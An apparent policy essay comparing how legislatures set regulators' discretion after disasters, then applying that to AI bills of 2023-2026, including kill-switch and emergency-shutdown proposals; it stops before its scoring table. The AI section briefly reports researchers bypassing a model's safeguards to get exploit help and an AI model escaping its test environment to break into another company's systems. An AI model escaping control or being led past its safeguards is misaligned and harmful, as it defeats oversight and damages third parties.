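### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, almost 17 months later.

Section 4115, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), requires oil tankers in US waters to have double hulls. For ships already in service, Congress wrote a 24-step timetable that set age limits by date for three sizes of ship. A single-hull tanker of the same size and delivery year (1986) as the Exxon Valdez could use most US ports until 2009, when it turned 23. After January 1, 2010, no tanker with a plain single hull could use them. The Coast Guard, which regulates shipping, could accept a substitute for a double hull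 only on vessels under 5,000 tons. It had to report to Congress on whether any other design protected the sea equally well, but only Congress could then change the rule. International rules for tankers let regulators approve alternative designs, according to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

Congress had good reason to think the Coast Guard would not require double hulls on its own. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) complained that the Coast Guard already had the power to turn away foreign tankers that broke the rules but declined to use it. At an international conference in 1978, the United States proposed double bottoms and lost heavily. In The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (1989), Brock Adams, who was transportation secretary at the time of the conference, described the Coast Guard as at best lukewarm about the idea. After the spill, the Alaska Oil Spill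 Commission (1990) concluded that shippers had stopped following the safety rules for Prince William Sound and the Coast Guard had stopped enforcing them. Federal accident investigators listed the Coast Guard's weak control of ship traffic among the accident's probable causes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*.

Even so, the Senate came close to leaving the decision with the Coast Guard. In August 1989, five months after the spill, Adams, by then a senator, proposed requiring double hulls by statute and lost 51 to 48. The Senate instead passed a measure that gave the Coast Guard a year to study the matter and required it to mandate double bottoms unless it could prove they were unnecessary. After further tanker accidents off California and Texas in 1990 helped keep the subject in the news, Congress removed that exception in the final law.

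The hull rule is also a clear case of legislators adopting an existing idea. Senators had been proposing double bottoms since 1975. But Henry Marcus, who chaired a study of tanker design, said a double hull would not have prevented this spill because the impact was violent enough to puncture both hulls (Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC*).

One part of section 4115 did leave the Coast Guard real discretion. It required the Coast Guard to write interim rules for existing tankers within 12 months that gave as much protection as was "economically and technologically feasible". Congress set no consequence for missing the deadline, and the Coast Guard issued the final rules in July 1996 and January 1997, about five years late. They required no structural changes to single-hull ships.

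### Airports after September 11

Congress moved much faster in 2001. President Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) on November 19, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and transferred airport security to it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The new TSA received some of the widest emergency powers in any safety law. If its head decides that a rule or security directive must be issued immediately, the agency can issue it without public notice and comment, the usual cost-benefit analysis or the transportation secretary's approval. The rule then stays in force unless an oversight board disapproves it. The agency's head can also exempt anyone from its security regulations in the public interest, and could hire screeners and set their pay outside the ordinary civil service rules.

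The same act gave the agency detailed instructions. The agency had 60 days to start screening all checked bags, until December 31, 2002 to install enough explosive detectors to scan every one, and a year to put federal screeners in every airport. Screeners had to be US citizens, wear uniforms and complete 40 hours of classroom training or its equivalent and 60 hours on the job, and they could not strike. Anyone who operated a scanner had to be able to tell apart every color on the screen. For bags that no detector had scanned, however, the act listed three acceptable screening methods and allowed any other the agency approved.

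This law was specific even though the two chambers had disagreed about who should do the screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* explains that the House wanted to allow private contractors to do it under federal supervision. Less than three weeks after the House passed its bill, the two chambers had agreed on federal employees, with a few exceptions. Legislators can evidently agree on specifics quickly when they want to offer voters a specific promise, in this case a federal officer at every checkpoint. Keeping the promise was harder, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-293* describes the agency struggling to hire and train more than 30,000 screeners in time.

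### Wall Street in 2010

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later. The act delegated more to agencies than any of the other four American laws. Congress told agencies to write hundreds of rules. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which could ban "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices, and a council of regulators that could bring large financial firms other than banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It banned banks from trading for their own profit but left five agencies to define the exceptions, which took them more than three years.

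The lobbyist's estimate that the act settled at most a quarter of the details is consistent with all this, though he gave it to a newspaper and may not have based it on a count. Lavertu quotes a lobbyist on the other side, representing older Americans, who worried that policymaking would now happen "out of the public eye".

Yet Congress did settle some matters itself, most firmly those that had angered it most. It abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen some of the failed lenders. It also restricted the emergency lending power that the Federal Reserve had used to rescue AIG. The Fed can now use that power only for programs open to many firms, and only if the Treasury secretary approves. The restriction to broad programs would add little to a count of provisions, but it took away the Fed's option to rescue a single firm, the choice that had outraged people.

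### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, and the pilots could not regain control.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking that a design meets its safety rules. Congress expanded this practice in a law that President Trump signed in 2018, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash. It required the FAA to delegate fully every function listed in a manufacturer's approved procedures, and to take one back only if an inspection or investigation showed that this was necessary for safety. The law did not cause the crashes, since the FAA had certified the plane in 2017. But it does show that Congress also reduced the FAA's discretion when few voters were watching,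 in that case to keep the agency from being strict.

Congress reversed direction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, 26 months after the first 737 MAX crash. By then, a House committee had found the FAA's oversight of Boeing grossly inadequate. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it inside a manufacturer. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical system until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Those assumptions had been central to both crashes. Companies must also disclose systems that can act without a pilot's command. Congress barred the FAA from certifying large airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after December 2022, but as that date arrived, it relaxed the deadline for planes already under review, including two unfinished versions of the MAX.

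### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011, led to meltdowns at three reactors of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The country's nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and critics at home and abroad blamed the regulator for deferring to the industry. In June 2012, Japan's parliament passed a law abolishing the agency.

The Diet replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent. The new body got more discretion than the old one had used and, in some respects, more than it had been given. It could write new safety standards and force existing reactors to meet them. Legislators gave it about ten months to put the standards into effect, and it met the deadline. The main rule they set themselves limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension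 of up to 20 years if the regulator agreed. In 2023 the Diet moved this limit into a law that the economy ministry administers, and let operators exclude some of the time a reactor had spent shut down from the total.

### The laws side by side

The table adds the 2010 oil spill from the Deepwater Horizon rig, which led to no statute on drilling safety.

| Disaster | Time to law | What legislators fixed | What they left to the regulator | Blame on the regulator |
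|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 11 months | Companies must prove drugs work | What counts as proof; immediate suspension | No, mostly praise |
| Exxon Valdez | 17 months | Double hulls; 24-step phase-out | Interim rules for old ships | Yes |
| September 11 attacks | 10 weeks | Federal screeners; baggage deadlines; training hours | Emergency rules without notice; exemptions | Yes, and it lost the job |
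| 2008 financial crisis | 22 months | Limits on emergency loans; end of one regulator | Hundreds of rules; which firms to supervise | Yes |
| 737 MAX crashes | 26 months | Limits on leaving checks to manufacturers; a cut-off date for old cockpit alerts | Most technical standards | Yes |
| Fukushima | 15 months | 40-year reactor life; end of the old regulator | Nearly all safety standards, old plants included | Yes, and legislators abolished it |
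| Deepwater Horizon | No law on drilling safety | Nothing | Existing powers unchanged | Yes |

### Do blame and surprise predict the result?

The earlier model of an AI regulator predicts that legislators tighten control when they distrust the regulator and loosen it when a hazard is unfamiliar. Three of the six laws fit. The FDA had earned trust, thalidomide had caused a kind of harm that few people had thought to test for, and Congress gave the agency broad powers. Tanker spills were a familiar hazard, the Coast Guard had a poor reputation, and Congress wrote the double-hull rule itself. In 2020 legislators thought the FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing, and they limited that reliance.

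September 11 and the financial crisis are poor tests of the model. In both cases people blamed regulators, but officials had also not foreseen the hazard, so the model makes no clear prediction and almost any law would have seemed to fit. Fukushima counts against the model. People had known about tsunamis for centuries and had good reason to distrust the regulator, so the model predicts less discretion, but the Diet gave the new regulator more.

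The discretion legislators gave seems to have depended on whether they kept the regulator they blamed. Congress kept the Coast Guard in 1990 and the FAA in 2020, and limited their discretion. In Japan, and at American airports, legislators moved the work to a new body and gave it wide powers. The model can account for this. Legislators had a loss of 21.6 when they delegated to an agency whose aims were 6 away from theirs, and a loss of 10.3 when they wrote a detailed statute. Delegating to a new agency only 3 away would give a loss of 7.2, so replacing the old agency is better than writing a detailed statute as long as setting up the new one adds less than about 3.1 to the loss. That works only if the new agency has different aims, and new agencies often inherit the old staff. Most of the Japanese authority's first employees came from the regulator it replaced.

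The limits also tend to restrict leniency. The Coast Guard can't accept single-hull tankers, the FAA can't hand certain judgments to Boeing, and the Fed can't rescue one favored firm, but none of these clauses stops a regulator from being stricter than the law requires. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula subtracts limits on leniency and limits on severity in the same way, so it would give the 2018 and 2020 aviation laws similar scores even though they made nearly opposite changes.

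Six cases are very few, and blame is hard to judge after the fact. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* summarizes an argument by Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese that critics and politicians nearly always blame regulation first, and that lawmakers then use the moment to promote projects that had lacked support. They add that disasters can happen even when regulation works well, because only a ban removes all risk. If regulators are blamed almost automatically, blame predicts little, and the useful sign is evidence from before the accident that they were close to industry. Such evidence existed for the Coast Guard by 1977.

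Legislators also tend to write the law before anyone has established what went wrong. The official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the financial crisis reported after the laws had passed, and the Diet's own inquiry into Fukushima reported a few weeks after Japan's law passed. The Exxon Valdez investigators finished just before the president signed the law. But Congress waited for detailed findings on the 737 MAX, and the limits it wrote match the causes of the crashes much better than the double-hull requirement matched the cause of the Exxon Valdez spill. Coglianese says elsewhere that regulation can improve after a disaster only if people assess clear-headedly what broke down and why. In *Policy Shock*, a collection of studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest having standing investigative agencies ready before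 a crisis.

### Disasters that led to no law

The main weakness of comparing these six laws is that the comparison leaves out disasters after which no law passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 disasters discredit a regulator, that legislators respond to eight of them with a law, and that six of those laws tighten control. Someone who reads only the laws will find that 75 percent of them tighten control, but this happens after only 30 percent of the disasters. The 30 percent figure is the relevant one for forecasting what follows an accident.

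The comparative literature has the same gap. In their closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), Balleisen and colleagues explain that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how regulation changes, not whether it does. They list Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and American mass shootings as crises that perhaps produced no significant change. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, describes the common refrain after a crisis, "Why didn't we do more", but such regret doesn't always lead to a statute.

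The Deepwater Horizon spill is the most useful case that a survey of passed laws leaves out, because it had all the conditions for a tight law. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, nearly 20 times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a reputation for being captured by the oil industry. Government investigators had reported in 2008 that employees in its revenue program had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The House passed a bill to tighten drilling rules in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

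Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* shows that attention faded too quickly after the Deepwater Horizon explosion for a law to pass. The New York Times and the Washington Post together ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In a Gallup poll a month after the explosion, Americans put protecting the environment ahead of producing energy by 16 points. By the following March they put energy first by nine points, its widest lead in the poll to that date. For the six disasters that did lead to laws, the median wait for a law was about 16 months.

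But regulation became much stricter. The Interior Department, which oversaw offshore drilling, halted new deep-water wells for six months. When a court ruled the halt too broad, the department issued a narrower one that had almost the same effect. It ordered chief executives to certify their companies' operations, wrote new rules on well design and blowout equipment, and made the oil industry's own voluntary safety standard compulsory. The interior secretary also ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three, though Carrigan found that this did little to change how the staff worked. Congress contributed $29 million in emergency money.

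This case shows that a disgraced regulator can keep its statutory discretion after a major disaster and use more of it. The old laws already let the department halt drilling and write rules, so legislators could wait. The FDA in 1961 and the Coast Guard in 1989 lacked either the power or the will to act. Studying only the laws passed after disasters therefore mostly captures cases in which existing powers had fallen short, which exaggerates how much alarm expands or narrows discretion.

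Second, judges can reduce discretion when legislators do nothing. The court that overturned the first halt also threw out the order on executives' certificates, because the agency had issued it without public notice and comment. Congress had exempted the TSA from that requirement in 2001. Before the court ruled, and about four months after the order, the department issued an interim rule that covered much of the same ground. An agency with fewer staff or a faster-moving hazard might not issue a replacement rule in time.

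Carrigan thinks the lack of a law may have been fortunate, because it kept Congress from locking in public preferences that lasted less than a year. He argues that a mostly symbolic reform, like the breakup, can give people time to decide what they want. That is a fair point about public opinion, but opinion is a poor guide to how dangerous deep-water wells are. The stricter drilling rules remained after opinion changed partly because an agency had already written them.

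In December 2008 a dam at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, failed and released a huge volume of coal ash. Congress passed no protective law. After Republicans won the House in 2010, the next Congress came close to passing a bill that would have taken away the EPA's authority to adopt strong rules on coal ash, according to *End Game Deregulation* (2012). Had it passed, a count of laws would have included Kingston as a disaster that led legislators to tighten control over a regulator, although the people alarmed by the spill had wanted the opposite.

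## What legislators wrote about AI after each alarm, 2023 to 2026

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of the Exxon Valdez spill or the September 11 attacks, but it has caused several smaller alarms since 2023. Legislators in Europe, the US states and Congress have responded with a lot of legislation. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are law. Nearly everything Congress has produced is still a bill or a draft, and sponsors can draft powers that would never pass a vote.

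### How worried the public is

In October 2026, 1 percent of the Americans in Gallup's poll named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from less than half a percent in July. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people for this poll, so the rise could be from four people to ten, which might easily be chance. The category also covers more than AI.

People are much gloomier when asked directly about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39 percent of adults thought AI does more harm than good, and 9 percent thought it does more good than harm. Seventy-nine percent expected it to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, and 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a poll in which voters also wanted the next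 president to back a slowdown in AI.

Broad worry of this kind makes it safe for legislators to vote for an AI safety bill. But voters probably won't check what the bill contains, or remember who delayed it, unless AI is one of their top priorities. AI had barely risen among the public's priorities by the fall of 2026, so Americans were uneasy but not yet alarmed.

Politicians were closer to alarm than voters were. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that two senators were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. The 2026 proposals therefore show how legislators behave when they and the press are frightened, and are weaker evidence of what they would do if voters were frightened too.

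Gallup's figures also make it hard to attribute the change in Congress to public opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. In 2026 Americans were about as negative as in 2023, but the bills in Congress had become much stronger.

### Europe adds a chapter, then a ban

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on such models before agreeing on the act that December. They wrote the computing threshold into the law but let the Commission change it. They listed developers' main duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, and left most of the details to a code of practice that the Commission's AI Office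 would organize. They also gave the Commission the powers over smaller models and market access that its AI Office now uses.

The chapter seems to fit the view that alarm leads legislators to hand over power, but they might have written much the same one just to keep up with the technology. ChatGPT was a new kind of product as well as a source of alarm, and the 2021 draft did not cover it.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, and this time alarm produced a fixed rule. The Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025 to reduce the burden on business, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. Around the new year, users had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produce sexualized images of real women and children. After the outcry, the Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable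 people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The ban leaves the Commission no choice about whether such systems are acceptable. The harm was easy to describe, nearly everyone objected to it, and a 2024 EU directive had already made it a crime to share such images, so legislators had wording to draw on. None of this is true of the risk that an AI model escapes its developer's control. The two episodes fit the earlier model of an AI regulator fairly well. That model predicts that legislators write the details themselves when they know what they want and can describe it accurately.

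### California and New York

California legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing threshold, while the cost threshold stayed in the statute. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire auditors every year. The attorney general could have taken developers that broke the law to court.

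Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, gave regulators less say over which models are covered than the vetoed bill would have. The statute sets the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a state department can only recommend that the legislature change them. Developers write their own safety plans, which they must publish and follow, and no state body can set a safety standard or halt a model.

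SB 53 followed a report by experts Newsom had consulted rather than an accident, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. It is a detailed law with a weak regulator, and it passed in a fairly calm year, which theories that explain detail as a response to public attention don't predict. More likely, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had shown legislators how strong a bill he would accept.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before the governor signed it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and signed it in December. The New York office can write rules to carry out the law, so it has somewhat more discretion than any body in California, but it cannot halt a model either.

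In November 2026 California published recommendations for a second law, which would add baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses them alongside federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, and argues that none of the proposals specifies clearly enough what evidence should trigger a shutdown. If legislators leave the trigger vague, the regulator will have to define it during the emergency.

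### Strong bills before the alarms

Members of Congress were proposing strong AI regulators before 2026. In 2024 senators introduced a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Neither bill passed, but the sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill were demanding a vote on it in September 2026. In that case alarm improved the chances of an existing bill.

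Presidents had also acted without Congress. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left the Commerce Department to revise that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to CSIS, his administration focused instead on winning an AI race with China and removing rules it considered burdensome.

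The administration nevertheless found that it could stop a model from reaching the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts the episode.

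As with the drilling halt after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the executive used a power it already had, without needing Congress to act. But an export control is poorly suited to a danger that comes from what the models would do for any user, because it let the department restrict only who used them.

### The kill switch bill

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment during a test and broke into another company's systems. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

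Roll Call sets out who would decide what:

- The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.
- The department's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents count.
- Legislators would fix the fines, at up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

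Of the American proposals, this one best fits the view that frightened legislators leave the problem to an agency. Congress would require a kill switch and set the penalty for not having one, but the agency would decide almost everything that determines whether the law applies to anyone.

Lieu and Moran had probably been working on the bill before the incident, since legislators rarely agree on a bipartisan bill from scratch in a week. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response to the incident, and the sponsors benefited from the attention.

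### One proposal from June to December

The best evidence of how alarm changes legislative text is a proposal that the same members of Congress kept revising. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They asked for comments before introducing it formally (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. By December Trahan had published a revised version.

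| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heavier duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, with more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Standards | The Commerce Department may set minimum quality standards | A new Commerce official must set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days |
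| Outside checks | Private verifiers report at least twice a year | A yearly audit for large developers, and continuous checks by a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Stopping a dangerous model | An attorney general asks a court | The commerce secretary orders it |
| State laws | No state laws aimed at model development for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports, with no end date |

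The June column draws on descriptions of the draft. The revenue line comes from a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax, and the power over standards comes from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes the audits and incident reports, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the role of attorneys general, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the limit on state laws. The July column comes mostly from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but the shorter deadline for incidents comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*.

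**Coverage.** Both versions set their numerical thresholds in the text. The change from June to July brought in some developers and excluded others. A company with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have faced the heavier duties under the July bill but not under the June draft. A company with no revenue would not face them under either version, however much it spent on dangerous models.

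The July bill lets the new official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and nobody else. But if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold and cover that developer.

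**Standards.** The under secretary would decide what a safety plan must contain, though the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls even this rulemaking power "narrow". Each developer would still choose the level of risk at which it stops. For the very largest developers, a licensed private verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Companies that want to be verifiers would propose their own tests, and the under secretary could license them only after finding every element of their plans adequate. The regulator's main choice would therefore be which verifiers to license.

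If the under secretary missed the 180-day deadline, developers would still have to publish plans with the contents listed in the bill within a year of enactment. This is similar to a statutory "hammer," a default that pushes an agency to act on time. The deadline may well be hard to meet because, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the bill creates the office with a single line in its definitions. The bill also cites some of its numbered definitions by letter, probably a leftover from an earlier draft.

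The largest change from June to July is in who can stop a model. The June draft left that decision to a judge, while the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's release, its development or the developer's own use of it after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

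Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on March 1.

1. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
2. The secretary would have to decide the outcome within 30 days of the request, so by April 10 at the latest.
3. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, after 45 days.
4. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order only by making a fresh finding each time.
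5. Only after a final order could the developer ask a court to review the decision, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional.

The secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days without having to defend the decision before a judge. That is more discretion than the interior secretary had in 2010, when a court threw out the first halt to deep-water drilling. But the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and Congress would have to receive a copy of each order within three days.

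The July incident would probably not have met the bill's trigger. A model escaped its developer's control, but nothing suggests that the incident threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars in damage. The developer would have had to report the escape as a loss of control. Under the kill switch bill, by contrast, a loss of control can justify a shutdown order, and the cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents are serious enough.

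The July bill would also remove discretion. It would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The government would therefore find it harder to repeat June's export controls, although it could argue that it was keeping technology from foreigners, not preventing a catastrophe.

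The laws passed after disasters mostly kept regulators from being too lenient, whereas the upward-only thresholds and exclusive emergency power in the July bill would keep the government from being too strict. Sponsors who feared only the AI companies would have had little reason to include either clause. Obernolte stressed protecting innovation when he introduced the bill, and both parties had just seen the Commerce Department cut off two models without warning.

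### How much the July incident changed the text

The July bill gives the regulator more power than the June draft. The break-in happened between the two, but there is good evidence that most of the change was already under way. The sponsors had spent seven weeks on comments, and the resulting changes narrowed the limits on state law and strengthened the audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The introduced text is time-stamped July 22, about a week after the break-in.

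The incident clearly changed the argument for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited it as the kind of event that should not stay secret. A month later, another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The sponsors would presumably have included containment from the start if they had written the bill around the incident.

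In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups cited a summer of incidents and whistleblower accounts in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

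The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The big change is that Trahan would now leave stronger state laws in place. The sponsors had first proposed suspending state laws on model development for three years, then permanently barring certain state duties. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

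State laws can limit the effect of a federal regulator's discretion unless federal law overrides them. Without an override, California could enforce a stricter rule than a lenient federal regulator chose, so a president who wanted weak oversight would have less control over the result.

### Approval before release, and limits on pace

Two stronger proposals appeared in the weeks after the midterm elections. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. His bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing regime that would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Private verifiers would do the assessments, as in the FRONTIER Act.

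Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

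The draft would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal would give a regulator so much influence over how companies develop their models, as opposed to which models they sell.

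The two proposals would have the regulator exercise judgment at different stages. Under MONITOR, a developer would have to wait for a decision on each model, so a small or slow agency would hold up releases. Under SAFE, the government would have to write standards first, and most of the measures would not start for 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. A small or slow agency would therefore leave many releases largely unregulated, at least until the standards were ready.

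Alarm clearly contributed to the SAFE proposal. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also cited recent incidents. Jacobs promised a law that could adapt as the technology changes. She attacked the companies for policing themselves but did not accuse any regulator of failing. In the earlier model of an AI regulator, legislators tighten control when they suspect the regulator, but Congress has never created an AI regulator that could be captured.

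### What alarm does not explain

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Trump administration officials had dismissed such risks for months before that. The announcement frightened people, but it also gave officials new information about what AI could do, so even a legislator who felt no alarm would have had reason to want a stronger regulator afterward.

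The two bills that go furthest and the SAFE outline's promise to let states adopt stronger rules all came after the Democrats' victory in November. The administration had put much of its effort on AI into overriding state laws, and Democrats who expect to run committees have less need to offer such an override in return for Republican votes. The elections probably explain the change on state laws better than any incident does. They explain less about emergency powers, which were already in the July bill.

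**Lobbying.** Companies also wanted a federal law and had views on its limits. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which the company later confirmed. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The July bill sets the same thresholds but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

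OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, which relied on private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, objects that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The industry, the safety groups and both parties all say they want a law, so the dispute is mostly over which powers it should contain.

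Legislators borrowed the parts of existing text that were easy to copy, such as definitions and reporting duties. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion were in California's SB 53 before any of the federal proposals of 2026. The June draft also included earlier bipartisan bills, one of which would write CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Science Committee (2026) had its own text that month to set up a similar center within 60 days. Legislators had much less to copy on emergency powers, where the proposals differ most.

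### Scoring the texts

Counting provisions, as Epstein and O'Halloran did, would hide most of these differences, so the illustrative scores below ask what a regulator could actually do. They are rough judgments made for this comparison, not published figures. Each power gets 0, 1 or 2:

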